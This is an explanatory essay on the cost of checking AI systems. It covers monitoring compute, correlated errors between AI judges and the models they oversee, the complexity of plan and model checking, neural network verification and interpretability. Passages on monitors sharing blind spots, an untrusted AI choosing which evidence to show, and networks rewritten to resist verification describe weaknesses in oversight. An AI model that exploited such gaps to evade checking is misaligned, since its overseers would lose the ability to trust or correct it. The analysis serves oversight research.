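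OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) predicts that models will "soon drive most security work", including defense against other models, so that safeguards can scale with capability. The company estimated that its monitoring uses roughly 20 percent as much computing as the activity it monitors. Some evidence suggests that checkers have to improve along with the models they check. *Variation in Verification* (2025) used one fixed model, GPT-4o, to check the answers of many others and found that the checking helped fairly weak models most.

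OpenAI's prediction has yet to be confirmed. In the same announcement, the company said it had paused reinforcement learning on its latest models for two weeks to strengthen safeguards, and that its largest planned training run was still on hold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* later described delays to parts of the development and release of Astra, the first model the company placed in its "Critical" category for cybersecurity. The 20 percent figure for monitoring does not include such delays.

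Shlegeris's approach becomes more demanding as token prices fall. In the earlier example, a $100 run needs $20 of AI checking and $50 of human time, a checking ratio of 0.7. If token prices drop tenfold, the ratio stays at 0.7 only if spending on human time also drops tenfold, to $5.

### When the checker shares the faults

Shared mistakes are a problem for AI filters and monitors too. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) supports Kim and colleagues' finding that more accurate models share more of their errors. It adjusted for accuracy and found that more capable models made more similar mistakes. AI checkers are therefore most likely to share models' mistakes when those mistakes are hard for people to see, which is also when people will depend on the checkers most.

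It is unclear how much a firm gains by buying its checker from another company. Kim and colleagues found that errors were substantially more correlated between models from the same developer, but *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) found that AI judges from different providers were about as correlated as judges from the same one. Using more computation may not help much either. In *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, even at high effort, language models repeated nearly all the confident errors of a different kind of AI judge.

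As a remedy, *Agreement Overstates Evidence* proposes giving less weight to agreement between judges that tend to make the same errors. If eight of ten judges prefer an answer and three of the eight tend to miss the same errors, the eight votes are weaker evidence than eight independent votes. Discounting the agreement makes firms less overconfident, but it doesn't reveal an error that every judge misses.

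Trębacz and colleagues looked for shared faults in their own system, in which the same underlying model writes and reviews code. Code authors made changes after 46 percent of the reviewer's comments on entirely AI-written submissions, compared with 53 percent for human-written ones. The researchers took this as a sign that oversight was holding up. But the reviewer doesn't comment on bugs it can't detect, so these percentages would look the same however many blind spots the writer and reviewer share.

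Leike replies that people can still read what the models do. A human-level AI researcher would be working in a field well known to human researchers, who could ask models to replicate the most interesting results many times. Jacob Pfau, one of Bowkis's coauthors, answered in a comment that an AI researcher makes small judgment calls throughout the work, from how to structure the code to what to plot. If so, no filter can pick out a short list of decisions for people to examine, and there are too many for people to examine them all. Replication by the same model would also tend to repeat its misjudgments.

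### Where the two sides part

Some of the disagreement is about what people have to check. Christiano, Wei and Shlegeris mostly have in mind a finished piece of work or a single action, while a company that releases a model is vouching for how it behaves in every situation. The amount of checking grows with the number of actions if reviewing them one at a time is enough, but it may grow with the far larger number of possible situations if the company has to approve all possible behavior in advance.

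The two sides also disagree about whether an untrusted AI can help its own checker. Prime factors are easy to check, whoever supplies them. But when an AI presents a business plan or a safety argument, it can choose which evidence to show. One proposal is to have a second AI argue against the first in front of a human judge.

How testing and monitoring costs scale in practice has to be measured. OpenAI's 20 percent is one company's estimate of the cost at one time, and a growth exponent can't be calculated from a single figure. That would take comparable figures from several generations of models.

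As computing gets cheaper, the amount that people must judge for themselves matters more. For a machine-checked proof, they may need to judge only the formal statement. It is much harder to hand over to machines the question of whether a set of experiments shows that a new model is safe. Bowkis and colleagues expect that even after people break such a question into smaller ones, some will still need human judgment, and experts will disagree about the answers.

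## Checking a plan and checking every situation an agent may meet

Researchers in automated planning write programs that choose sequences of actions for robots, delivery fleets and spacecraft. They have long studied how much harder it is to check everything a system might do than to check one thing it did. For many settings, they have worked out how hard it is to find a plan and how hard it is to check one.

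### Checking one plan

Classical planning is the simplest setting. The starting situation is known, and every action has only one possible result. A state specifies which facts are true. An action has preconditions, which must hold before the agent can take it, and effects, which change some of the facts.

In *Introduction to AI Planning*, Aiello and Georgievski (2024) give the example of a person who is inside a locked house without the keys and wants to be outside with them. Three yes-or-no facts (whether the person is inside, whether they have the keys and whether the door is locked) give eight states. One plan is to get the keys, unlock the door and leave.

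A program can check this plan by following it. It confirms that the person has the keys before unlocking the door and that the door is unlocked before the person leaves. It updates the facts after each action and compares the final state with the goal. Because this takes one test per step, *On the Computational Complexity of Plan Verification, (Bounded) Plan-Optimality Verification* (Lin, Olz and colleagues, 2024) places plan checking in P.

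Tom Bylander proved in 1994 that deciding whether any plan exists is PSPACE-complete, meaning that the problem belongs to the class PSPACE and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem in that class. *On the Compilability and Expressive Power of Propositional Planning Formalisms* (Nebel, 2011) showed that the problem stays in PSPACE even in richer planning languages, where an action's effects can depend on the circumstances. The number of possible actions alone can be very large. In a freight example from Aiello and Georgievski with 250 trucks, 250 containers and 720 locations, there are 45 million ways to load one container onto one truck.

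Plans can also be exponentially long. The Tower of Hanoi puzzle with 30 disks fits in a short paragraph, but solving it takes more than a billion moves. Checking the solution takes more than a billion tests, but the solver also had to write out that many moves. The work of checking grows no faster than the length of the plan, so the growth exponent for this kind of check is at most about 1.

That changes if the planner provides a short program that prints the moves. The checker must then run the program for a billion steps or find a way to reason about its code. A policy is like such a program because a short description can specify an enormous amount of behavior.

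### Checking that the work followed a procedure

Employers and regulators often care how the work was done as well as whether it reached the goal. In hierarchical planning, a solution has to come from breaking an approved task down in approved ways. *A Structural Complexity Analysis of Hierarchical Task Network Planning* (Brand, Ganian and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of going to work, which is split into leaving the house, traveling and setting up at the office. Leaving the house could then mean taking the stairs or the elevator.

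Behnke, Höller and Biundo (2015) proved in *On the Complexity of HTN Plan Verification* that checking a record of actions against such a procedure is NP-complete, even when the checker is given the actions in an order that works. The hard part is figuring out which action belonged to which subtask.

Suppose an agent works on several subtasks at once, each a fixed sequence of 100 "read" and "write" steps, and its log shows only the merged sequence. To check whether the log could have come from those subtasks, a checker can track how far along each one might be. With 3 subtasks there are about a million combinations of positions, and with 20 about 10^40. Brand and colleagues proved that the check takes polynomial time if the number of parallel sequences has a fixed limit, but is NP-complete without one.

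The check is easy if the agent labels each log entry with its subtask, because a single pass can then confirm that each subtask's steps appear in the right order. The checker doesn't have to trust the labels, since any labeling that passes proves that the actions are consistent with the procedure.

Finding a hierarchical plan is harder still. If there is no limit on its length, no algorithm can always determine whether one exists.

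### Unknown starting points

An agent often has to act without knowing everything about its situation. *A Logic Programming Approach to Knowledge-State Planning* uses a standard puzzle in which one of several packages contains a bomb, and dunking a package in a toilet disarms any bomb inside. The agent doesn't know which package has the bomb, so a safe plan must include dunking every package. If dunking a package may clog the toilet, the plan must also include a flush between dunkings.

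With 40 unknown yes-or-no facts, there are about a trillion possible starting states, and the plan has to work from every one. A single starting state where it fails is enough to reject it, and checking such a plan is coNP-complete. Finding a plan of limited length is complete for the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, according to *Thirty years of Epistemic Specifications* (2021). Problems at this level combine two kinds of search, such as asking whether some plan works from every starting state. With no limit on length, *A Dynamic Epistemic Framework for Conformant Planning* (2016) gives the complexity of finding a plan as EXPSPACE-complete, which means the memory needed can grow exponentially.

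Checking a plan rises to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy when the world has rules that change other facts after an action. Hoffmann, Bertoli and colleagues proved this for programs that combine web services, such as travel booking, in *Message-Based Web Service Composition, Integrity Constraints, and Planning under Uncertainty* (2014). They also found that checking drops back to coNP-complete if every effect of an action involves something the action has just created, such as a new ticket, and the rules cannot carry the change over to older things.

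The complexity of checking a plan also rises to the second level when the plan branches on what the agent knows. *Knowledge-Based Programs as Plans* (Lang and Zanuttini, 2013) describes a repair program that tests a component if the agent doesn't know whether it works, and repairs it if the agent knows it doesn't. A checker following the program has to work out what the agent knows at each branch, which is itself a hard problem.

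Checking a program is far harder if it has loops, and the problem is then EXPSPACE-complete. Lang and Zanuttini point to programs that handle about n yes-or-no facts and are not much longer than n, but run for $2^{2^n} - 1$ steps before stopping. For n = 8, that is about 10^77 steps. The alternative is a policy that branches only on its latest observation, which is quick to run but can be exponentially longer.

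### Actions with uncertain results

When actions can fail, checking a plan means checking whether it succeeds often enough. Littman, Goldsmith and Mundhenk, in *The Computational Complexity of Probabilistic Planning*, use the example of building a sand castle. Each attempt to dig a moat succeeds half the time. Each attempt to build the castle succeeds half the time with a moat and a quarter of the time without one.

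Suppose the plan is to dig twice and then build. The chance of having a moat after two attempts is 3/4, so the plan succeeds with probability

$\frac{3}{4} \times \frac{1}{2} + \frac{1}{4} \times \frac{1}{4} = 0.4375$

This calculation is short because only one fact matters before the last step. In general, the number of possible histories can double with every uncertain step. Deciding whether a plan's chance of success exceeds a given threshold is PP-complete. PP contains questions about whether more than half of a huge number of possibilities pass a quick test, and neither answer is known to have a short proof. Finding a good enough plan is complete for NP^PP, the class of problems solvable by guessing an answer and checking it with a solver for PP problems.

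Estimating the success rate takes much less computation. About 10,000 simulated runs give it to within roughly one percentage point, however long the plan is, but a failure that occurs once in a billion runs would probably not appear in them.

The closest thing to an agent's policy in this work is a plan with loops, such as one that keeps digging and building until the castle is finished. Finding such a plan and checking one are both PSPACE-complete. They are this hard because the input describes the world compactly, through facts that can be true or false. If the input instead lists every state separately, Littman and colleagues' results show that checking is in P even for plans with loops, but the list may be too long to write out.

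The table compares the two problems when the plan must stay within a limited size.

| Setting | Finding a plan | Checking a given plan |
|---|---|---|
| Known start, certain effects | NP-complete | In P |
| Approved procedure | NP-complete | NP-complete |
| Unknown start, fixed sequence of actions | Second level | coNP-complete |
| Branching on knowledge, no loops | Third level | Second level |
| Branching on knowledge, with loops | EXPSPACE-complete | EXPSPACE-complete |
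| Chance, fixed sequence of actions | NP^PP-complete | PP-complete |
| Chance, with loops | PSPACE-complete | PSPACE-complete |

Checking a plan is never in a harder complexity class than finding one that is guaranteed to work. One way to find a plan is to guess it and then check it, so finding is at most one guess harder than checking. Once checking is at least as hard as PSPACE, the extra guess doesn't change the class. Checking therefore loses its advantage over finding as plans come to resemble policies.

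### Checking every state a system can reach

Model checking is a way to prove that a design meets a requirement in every situation it can reach. The model consists of the design's possible states, its starting state and the transitions between states. The engineer writes the requirement in a temporal logic, a language for statements about what happens over time. A program then explores the model until it finds a violation or has covered every reachable state.

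Suppose an AI agent controls the lock in the house example and can lock the door at any moment. The person can unlock it only with the keys, and can pick them up or put them down only indoors. The requirement is that the person is never outside without the keys while the door is locked.

The program starts with the person inside a locked house without the keys. It lists every state one transition away, then every new state one transition from those, and so on. After five transitions it finds a violation: the person gets the keys, unlocks the door, puts the keys down and leaves, and then the agent locks the door. This list of steps is called a counterexample, and an engineer can check it as easily as any other plan.

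The engineer then changes the agent so that it locks the door only when the person is inside or has the keys. The search now reaches every state except the forbidden one, seven of the eight, and stops because no transition leads to a new state. If the model describes the house correctly, this proves that the lockout can never happen.

Looking for a violation is the same problem as planning, with the forbidden state as the goal. Reviewing one run of an agent is like checking a plan, which is in P. Showing that no run can reach the forbidden state means showing that no plan reaches it, which is PSPACE-complete when the model has a compact description. One easier case is when actions only make facts true and never require a fact to be false. The checker can then keep adding facts that could become true until there are none left to add, which takes polynomial time. The system is safe if the forbidden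 fact never appears.

How hard a requirement is to check also depends on the logic it is written in. Computation Tree Logic (CTL) can express what is possible from each state, such as "from every reachable state, there is a way back inside". Checking a CTL requirement takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by the length of the requirement. Linear Temporal Logic (LTL) can express what must happen in every run, such as "whenever someone rings the bell, the door eventually opens". Checking an LTL requirement is PSPACE-complete, and the standard method takes time proportional to the size of the model multiplied by a number that can grow exponentially with the length of the requirement.

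For a model with a million transitions and a requirement of length 10, that means roughly 10 million steps for CTL and a billion for LTL. A laptop can handle both. Requirements are usually short, so model size is normally the bigger problem.

### State explosion

A system of 20 components with 10 states each can have 10^20 joint states. Checking them all at a billion per second would take about 3,200 years, and storing one bit for each would take 12.5 million terabytes.

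Adding a 21st component makes the exhaustive search take ten times as much work. If every component takes about the same work to build, it adds only 5 percent to the work of production. This is the clearest case in which checking outgrows production, because the work of checking grows exponentially with the number of components while the work of building grows linearly. No fixed growth exponent can therefore relate the two.

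Engineers have several ways to avoid visiting the states one at a time. One is symbolic model checking, which handles whole sets of states at once. For example, the condition "component 1 is idle" describes 10^19 of the 10^20 states with a single test. *Conformant Planning via Symbolic Model Checking* (2011) explains how to represent such sets with binary decision diagrams, compact flowcharts of yes-or-no tests. Its planner uses them to explore longer and longer plans and reports failure only if no plan exists.

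The diagrams stay small only if the set has a regular structure. The computer scientist Randal Bryant proved that diagrams for circuits that multiply numbers grow exponentially no matter how the engineer orders the tests.

Bounded model checking looks only at runs of at most k steps. It turns the question of whether anything can go wrong in those runs into a logical formula and passes it to a solver. In the original house example, the search finds the lockout only when k is at least five. The method is good at finding bugs, but to prove that there are none, the engineer also needs to know that k steps are enough, and the number required can be exponential.

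Abstraction removes detail. If the engineer treats each of the 20 components as only busy or idle, about a million joint states remain. When the simplified model allows everything the real system can do, a proof that the model is safe also covers the system. But the model may also allow things the real system can't do, and these can cause false alarms. The engineer, or a program, then has to put detail back until the false alarms stop, which in bad cases means restoring most of the original model.

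All these methods use structure that engineers put into the design or can discover in it. They also need a model of the surroundings. Engineers can realistically build one for a door lock or a processor, but there is no complete list of states and transitions for an agent that browses the web and writes to strangers. A company can more easily model the software that limits what the agent may do, such as its file permissions and spending caps. It could then prove, for example, that the agent can never spend more than $500, but not that it will spend the money well.

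### Producing with and without a guarantee

In reactive synthesis, a program takes a requirement and builds a controller guaranteed to meet it whatever its environment does. Amir Pnueli and Roni Rosner proved in 1989 that synthesis from LTL requirements is 2EXPTIME-complete, so its worst-case running time is doubly exponential in the length of the requirement. For a requirement of length 10, an exponential such as $2^{10}$ is about a thousand, while a double exponential such as $2^{2^{10}}$ has 309 digits.

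Synthesis is therefore provably harder than checking a given controller against the same requirement, which needs only PSPACE. Unlike many comparisons in complexity theory, this doesn't rest on an unproven conjecture. (Engineers can do much better with restricted requirements. For one widely used form, synthesis takes time polynomial in the number of states.)

Training an AI system differs from synthesis because it ends when the developer's chosen budget runs out, and it produces a policy whether or not that policy behaves acceptably in every situation. Checking the policy can therefore take many times as much work as training it. This is consistent with the results on synthesis, because training leaves out the work that makes synthesis so hard, which is ensuring acceptable behavior in every situation.

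Whether checking takes more work than producing depends on what the producer has to deliver. Checking takes less work than building a controller and proving it correct, but it can take vastly more work than producing something that works in most tests. AI companies mostly do the latter, so the second comparison is the relevant one for them.

A producer can narrow the gap by supplying evidence along with the policy. For the repaired lock, one useful piece of evidence is the statement "the person is inside, or has the keys, or the door is unlocked". This statement is an invariant, meaning it is true at the start and every possible action keeps it true. Since it also rules out the forbidden state, the system is safe. The checker has to consider only single steps rather than whole histories.

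For the system of 20 components, a solver can often confirm a short invariant without listing the 10^20 states. Planning researchers have developed similar evidence. *Unified View of Computational Problems Under Top-Quality Planning* (2024) cites certificates of unsolvability, which a separate program can use to confirm that a goal cannot be reached. But some safe systems probably have no short invariant. If every safe system had one, PSPACE would collapse to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy, which few complexity theorists expect.

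Ordinary training doesn't produce an invariant, and finding one afterwards requires reasoning about the neural network itself. A developer could instead require the policy to take a form that is easy to check, much as Christiano's customer rejects a program that doesn't obviously stop. But the best policy in that form may be less capable than one trained without that restriction.

### Whether checking is harder than the task

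Sikka and Sikka (2025), in *Hallucination Stations On Some Basic Limitations of Transformer-Based Language Models*, argue that AI agents can't generally check one another's work because "verification of a task is often harder than the task itself". Their main example is the traveling salesperson problem, where the task is to check a claim that a route is the shortest one that visits each of 20 cities and returns to the start. A checker that compared the route with every alternative would have to consider about 6 × 10^16 routes.

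A person could check by hand that a round trip through 20 cities visits each city once, add up the 20 distances, and compare the total with a limit such as 1,000 kilometers. Checking that no shorter route exists is hard. Lin and colleagues found the same difference in classical planning, where checking that a plan works is in P and checking that it is the shortest is coNP-complete. Checking only that a plan is within a given number of steps of the shortest is no easier in general.

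The example doesn't show that checking is harder than the task, either. Finding the shortest route by brute force also requires comparing 6 × 10^16 routes, so a checker who solves the problem again does about the same amount of work. If the task is just to produce a valid route, the checker only has to confirm that the route is valid, which is easy.

Checking also doesn't require brute force. Sikka and Sikka assume a checker without precomputed bounds, heuristics or approximations. The Held–Karp algorithm, an exact method from 1962, uses none of these. It finds the best way to cover each subset of the cities, building from small subsets to large ones. For 20 cities this takes roughly 400 million steps, which a laptop can do in seconds. The running time still grows exponentially, and the method becomes impractical well before 100 cities, but a producer can supply a certificate that a route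 is the shortest. In 2009, researchers published one for a route through 85,900 locations.

An approximate answer is often good enough. The shortest network of roads that connects all the cities is easy to compute and is never longer than the shortest round trip. If that network is 800 kilometers long and the proposed route is 1,000, the route is at most 25 percent longer than the best one.

Sikka and Sikka's second argument is about how much computation a language model can do. Most language models are transformers, which produce each token with one forward pass, a single calculation through the whole network. For an input of N tokens, each represented by d numbers, they estimate that a pass takes about $N^2 \times d$ operations. One small model used 109,243,372,873 operations on every 17-token prompt, whether the prompt was about renewable energy or algebra. They conclude that a model can't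 correctly carry out, or check, a task that needs more than about $N^2 \times d$ operations.

That limit applies to one forward pass, but their theorem also covers agents, and the argument fails for agents because they make many forward passes, each of which can build on the output of earlier ones. An agent can also write a program and run it on an ordinary processor. No forward pass could have factored RSA-896, but Claude helped Weis do it by adapting existing software. Sikka and Sikka themselves say that combined systems and groups of models can do more than a single model.

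They doubt that reasoning models, which write out long chains of thought before answering, escape the limit. One reason they give is that each step still uses a bounded amount of computation. But so does every instruction in a processor, and the processor does long calculations by executing many of them. Their stronger reason is that reasoning models produce far too few tokens for many tasks. A model that writes a million tokens can't work through 10^16 routes in its chain of thought, but it can write the Held–Karp program in a few dozen lines and run it on a processor.

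They also claim that checking the answer to a task that takes $n^3$ steps will generally take at least $n^3$ steps. One of their examples, multiplying two tables of numbers by the ordinary method, is a counterexample, because Freivalds's randomized test checks the product in about $n^2$ steps.

Sikka and Sikka's point about state explosion in software is stronger. An agent might write 20 interacting components in an afternoon, and giving the checker a processor wouldn't make their 10^20 joint states searchable. It would help far more if the agent had to design the components around a short invariant and supply that invariant with the code.

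## Checking the neural network itself

An agent can design software around a short invariant, but the neural network that runs the agent wasn't designed that way. Training sets the network's parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behavior, without producing an explanation of why they work. Any guarantee about the network has to be derived from those numbers.

Verifying a network for all inputs means proving that every input of a certain kind leads to an output of a certain kind. Even stating the requirement can be difficult. *Verification of Neural Networks* (Bollig, 2026) points out that it is very hard to define mathematically which pictures show a dog, and that anyone who could would probably not need a network to recognize dogs. Researchers therefore prove narrower properties. One is robustness, meaning that small changes to a picture don't change its label. Another is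 fairness, for example that an applicant's sex never affects a credit decision.

### Why the cases multiply

Many networks consist of ReLU units. Each unit computes a weighted sum of its inputs and outputs the sum if it is positive (the unit is "on") or zero if it isn't ("off"). For any fixed pattern of on and off units, the network reduces to a linear formula that is easy to check, but n units can have up to $2^n$ such patterns.

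Bollig gives an example with two inputs and three units:

$h_1 = \max(0,\ 0.33x_1 + 0.2x_2)$

$h_2 = \max(0,\ -0.1x_1 + 1.13x_2)$

$h_3 = \max(0,\ 1.03x_1 - 1.03x_2)$

$\text{output} = 0.07 + 0.24h_1 + 0.84h_2 + 0.97h_3$

The network seems to compute the larger of its two inputs. Given 3 and 2, it outputs 3.049. Given 4 and 9, it outputs 9.026, and given 4 and 93, it outputs 92.79. A tester who tried only these inputs might conclude that the network is never off by more than about 0.2.

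Checking the network for all inputs from 0 to 100 means going through its activation patterns. Three units allow eight patterns, but only three of those patterns matter in this range. The error in the table is the output minus the larger input.

| Units that are on | Output | Error |
|---|---|---|
| 1 and 2 | $0.07 - 0.0048x_1 + 0.9972x_2$ | −0.69 to 0.07 |
| 1, 2 and 3 | $0.07 + 0.9943x_1 - 0.0019x_2$ | −0.69 to 0.07 |
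| 1 and 3 | $0.07 + 1.0783x_1 - 0.9511x_2$ | −0.52 to 7.90 |

The second unit switches off when the first input is more than about 11 times the second, and the network can then be badly wrong. For example, given 100 and 0, it outputs 107.9. None of the three tests included such a case.

A person can work through three units by hand. Each network in ACAS Xu, a set of networks that advise aircraft how to turn to avoid a collision, has 300 units and about 2 × 10^90 possible patterns. Another unit adds only a few operations to each run of the network, but it can double the number of patterns. The same mismatch occurs in model checking when a system gains another component.

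Verification programs avoid checking most of the patterns by calculating bounds. If both inputs in the example are between 10 and 20, the second unit's sum is at least −0.1 × 20 + 1.13 × 10 = 9.3, so the unit is always on and the bad pattern can't occur. The first unit is always on too, which leaves two patterns. The best programs calculate bounds for the whole network and split the problem into cases only when the bounds are too loose to settle the question.

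How well verification works depends on how the network is built as well as on what it computes. *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)* (Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues, 2026) describes Relusplitter, a tool that rewrites a network so that more of its units can switch on and off. The new network computes the same function, but its properties are harder to verify. Researchers use the tool to make test problems for verifiers, but a developer with something to hide could use the same method.

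### Logical puzzles inside a network

Guy Katz and colleagues proved in 2017 that it is NP-complete to decide whether a ReLU network has an input within given limits that produces an output within given limits. Showing that no such input exists is therefore coNP-complete, so a safe network may have no short proof of its safety.

The problem is this hard because a network can encode a logical formula. Suppose each input is 0 for false or 1 for true. The condition "a or b or not c" can be encoded as a unit that computes max(0, c − a − b), which is 1 when the condition is false and 0 when it is true. Finding an input that makes all these units output 0 then means solving the formula. Ladner and colleagues describe a set of test networks built on this idea, with two more units per variable to rule out inputs between 0 and 1. A formula with 100 variables and 500 conditions needs only 700 units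 in a single layer.

Measuring exactly how often a network misbehaves is harder still. Marzari and Marchesini (2026), in *Probabilistic Verification of Recurrent Neural Networks for Single and Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, study policies that carry a memory from one step to the next. They prove that calculating the share of possible memories that lead to a bad action is #P-hard. (#P is the class of problems that ask how many solutions there are, where NP asks only whether there is one.)

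They estimate the share by sampling instead. A simple random sample would consist mostly of memories that could never arise from anything the agent might experience, so Marzari and Marchesini train a second network to recognize the ones that could. The quality of the check then depends on that network too.

### Transformers and texts of any length

These results apply to networks with a fixed number of inputs, but a transformer can read texts of different lengths. *Transformer Encoder Satisfiability* (Sälzer, Alsmann and Lange, 2024) studies the problem of deciding whether a given transformer accepts any text at all. Many safety questions can be put in this form. For example, proving that a spam filter blocks every message with certain keywords means proving that it accepts no text containing them.

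Sälzer and colleagues prove that it is undecidable whether an idealized transformer with unlimited precision accepts any text at all. The problem stays undecidable even if the number of bits grows only with the logarithm of the text's length. On real hardware, which uses a fixed number of bits for each number, the problem is decidable but can be NEXPTIME-hard, because the shortest accepted text may be exponentially long.

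In *Transformers are Inherently Succinct*, Bergsträßer, Cotterell and Lin (2025) prove a stronger result for transformers in which each position attends to exactly one other position. Deciding whether such a transformer accepts any text is EXPSPACE-complete, even at fixed precision, and deciding whether two of them accept the same texts is also EXPSPACE-complete. Under standard assumptions, the worst cases therefore take doubly exponential time.

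The proof uses texts made of numbered entries, such as 0000a, 0001b and 0010c. A small transformer can check that the numbers count up without a gap and that neighboring letters follow given rules. A full list of entries can represent a computer's memory at one moment, and the transformer can check that each list follows correctly from the one before. Such a transformer may accept only texts of doubly exponential length. A finite automaton, a machine whose states are listed one by one, would need doubly exponentially many states to do the same work. The transformer is hard to check because it packs so much behavior into so few parameters.

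But no user can type a text that long. If a company limits prompts to a million tokens, it only needs to rule out bad prompts up to that length. Sälzer and colleagues show that this version is NP-complete when the running time is measured against the length limit, and NEXPTIME-complete when it is measured against the number of digits in the limit. The problem is therefore decidable, unlike the version with no limit, but trying every prompt is still infeasible. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^50 prompts of ten tokens. According to *From Transformers to Weighted Automata* (2026), a checker that can only run the model, without using its internal structure, may have to try them all.

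Short programs in C-RASP, a language designed to express what transformers can learn, can be quick to verify even though verifying C-RASP programs is undecidable in general. *Synthesis and Verification of Transformer Programs* (Jiang, Hague and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that learned and verified each of its test programs in at most 300 seconds. One such program recognizes texts in which every opening bracket has a matching closing one. The tool learns programs from examples and doesn't extract them from a trained transformer, so its proofs don't cover transformers that learned the same tasks.

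### What current verifiers can handle

The 2026 competition tested 13 verification tools on the same problems. The winner, α,β-CROWN, settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, or 94 percent, within time limits that were often a few minutes or less. The people who propose the problems choose networks with the tools' limits in mind, so this percentage is weak evidence of how well the tools work on networks in general.

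The largest network in the competition was VGGNet16, an image classifier with 138 million parameters. Two transformer-based image classifiers had only 68,000 to 76,000 parameters, because their designers had made them shallow and narrow enough to verify. They classify about 60 percent of pictures correctly. Leading AI companies mostly don't publish the sizes of their models, but Kimi K2, which the Chinese company Moonshot released openly in 2025, has about a trillion parameters. That is roughly 7,000 times as many as VGGNet16 and 13 million times as many as the larger transformer.

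The properties are also narrow. A typical problem for one of these transformers is to determine whether changing each color value in a single 32-by-32-pixel picture by up to 1/255 could change the label. One set of problems does require a property to hold in every state a controller might encounter, within set limits, but its networks have two to six inputs and at most about 4,000 parameters.

A network's size alone is a poor predictor of how hard it is to verify. Some networks in the competition have tens of millions of parameters but only two inputs, so there are far fewer situations to check. A language model is hard to verify both because it is enormous and because its input can be almost any text.

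AI systems are making verifiers easier to build. Researchers at Stony Brook University created the runner-up, Vibecheck, in two months with Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code. It settled 3,108 problems, and none of its results counted as incorrect. Better tools will let people verify a wider range of networks, but they would have to improve enormously to handle a network with a trillion parameters.

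The verifiers also need checking. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one answer that was incorrect or lacked a valid counterexample, and one of the better tools gave 94 such answers. When a tool reports a violation, anyone can confirm it by running the network on the input. But users currently have to trust a report of no violation unless another tool finds a counterexample. The organizers hope eventually to require a proof that a separate program can check.

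### Explaining a single decision

Interpretability researchers try to explain why a network behaves as it does, which could let people check its reasons without proving anything about every input. But some explanations are claims about a huge number of inputs. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a journal that uses an AI system to reject papers. An author might be told that the paper was rejected because it has more than ten pages and a font smaller than 11 points, which is enough for rejection regardless of its content. To confirm this, a checker has to show that the system would reject every paper with those two features.

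Barceló and colleagues compare ReLU networks with two simpler kinds of model. All three take only yes-or-no inputs. One of the simpler models is a single unit that compares a weighted sum of its inputs with a threshold. The other is a decision diagram, which generalizes the decision tree and tests inputs one after another.

| Question about a decision | Decision diagram | Single unit | ReLU network |
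|---|---|---|---|
| Would changing at most k facts reverse it? | P | P | NP-complete |
| Are these facts enough to guarantee it? | P | P | coNP-complete |
| Are there k facts that guarantee it? | NP-complete | P | Second level |
| How many inputs that share these facts get a "yes"? | P | #P-complete | #P-complete |

"Second level" again means the second level of the polynomial hierarchy. Every question is hard for ReLU networks, and the last is hard even for a single unit. Sampling can estimate the answer to the last question well, but it can't confirm that particular facts guarantee a decision.

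### Finding the circuit behind a behavior

Another way to explain a behavior is to find a circuit, a small part of the network responsible for it. Adolfi, Vilas and Wareham (2025) analyze many versions of this search in *The Computational Complexity of Circuit Discovery for Inner Interpretability*. They study multilayer perceptrons, which are the simplest layered networks and form part of every standard transformer.

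One version of the problem is to find a circuit of limited size that gives the same output as the full network when the other units are removed. This is NP-complete for a single input, and it rises to the second level of the polynomial hierarchy if the circuit has to match the network on every input. Finding a small set of units whose removal changes the output for a given input is also NP-complete. These problems remain hard even when the network has only a few layers, and several kinds of approximation are intractable too.

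Some narrower questions are easy to answer. For example, a researcher can find all the units that respond strongly to one set of examples, such as pictures of dogs, and weakly to another by running the network once on each example and comparing the results.

It is also easy to find a circuit that reproduces the network's output for one input and contains at least one unit whose removal would change that output. One way is to remove units one at a time until the output changes, then put the last one back. This takes at most 10,000 runs for a network with 10,000 units. But the circuit may still contain thousands of units that do nothing useful, and it may fail to reproduce the network's output for other inputs.

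Adolfi and colleagues think this explains why researchers sometimes find a circuit that works on their test examples but fails on others. Automated methods that remove one component at a time can find circuits of the easier kind. This is a problem for safety, because a company mainly wants to know whether the circuit accounts for the network's behavior in situations nobody has tested.

A researcher can test whether a behavior on one input survives the removal of any combination of units drawn from 20 suspected ones, because there are only about a million combinations to try. With 60 suspected units there are about 10^18, which is too many to try in practice.

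### What interpretability costs on real models

Researchers who study language models rarely look for the smallest circuit or prove that it is correct. Many instead use sparse autoencoders, extra networks that describe a model's internal activity as a combination of features. Many of these features correspond to something a person can recognize, such as a city or a programming error, and only a few are active at a time.

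In 2024, Google DeepMind released Gemma Scope, a collection of more than 400 sparse autoencoders for its Gemma 2 models. Training them took about 15 percent as much compute as training the Gemma 2 model with 9 billion parameters. That amount is manageable, and the company needs to do this training only once per model. But the autoencoders provide only terms for describing the model, and someone still has to use them to find out whether the model behaves acceptably.

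That second step takes much more work for each case. In 2025, Anthropic's researchers traced which features led to which others as Claude 3.5 Haiku answered a prompt. They reported that a person needed a few hours to understand the resulting diagram, even for a prompt of only tens of words. The method gave them satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even then it captured only part of what the model did.

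If each attempt takes three hours at $100 an hour and one in four succeeds, each successful explanation costs $1,200 on average. The model's answer to a short prompt costs less than a cent, so the checking ratio is well above 100,000. AI systems could do much of the reading, but people would then have to trust one model's account of what another was doing.

A company can't explain every answer at that price, but it could explain a few hundred that matter most, such as cases where a model behaved deceptively in a test. Simple classifiers that monitor a model's internal activity as it works are far cheaper, but they flag suspicious activity without explaining it.

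### Networks that are easier to check

These hardness results also concern worst cases, and training might produce networks with a more convenient structure. Adolfi and colleagues accept this possibility but say the evidence so far suggests otherwise, since practical methods often find circuits that are too large or that fail outside the test examples. The competition results are somewhat more encouraging, because verifiers settle most of the problems, including many about networks with far too many units to check pattern by pattern.

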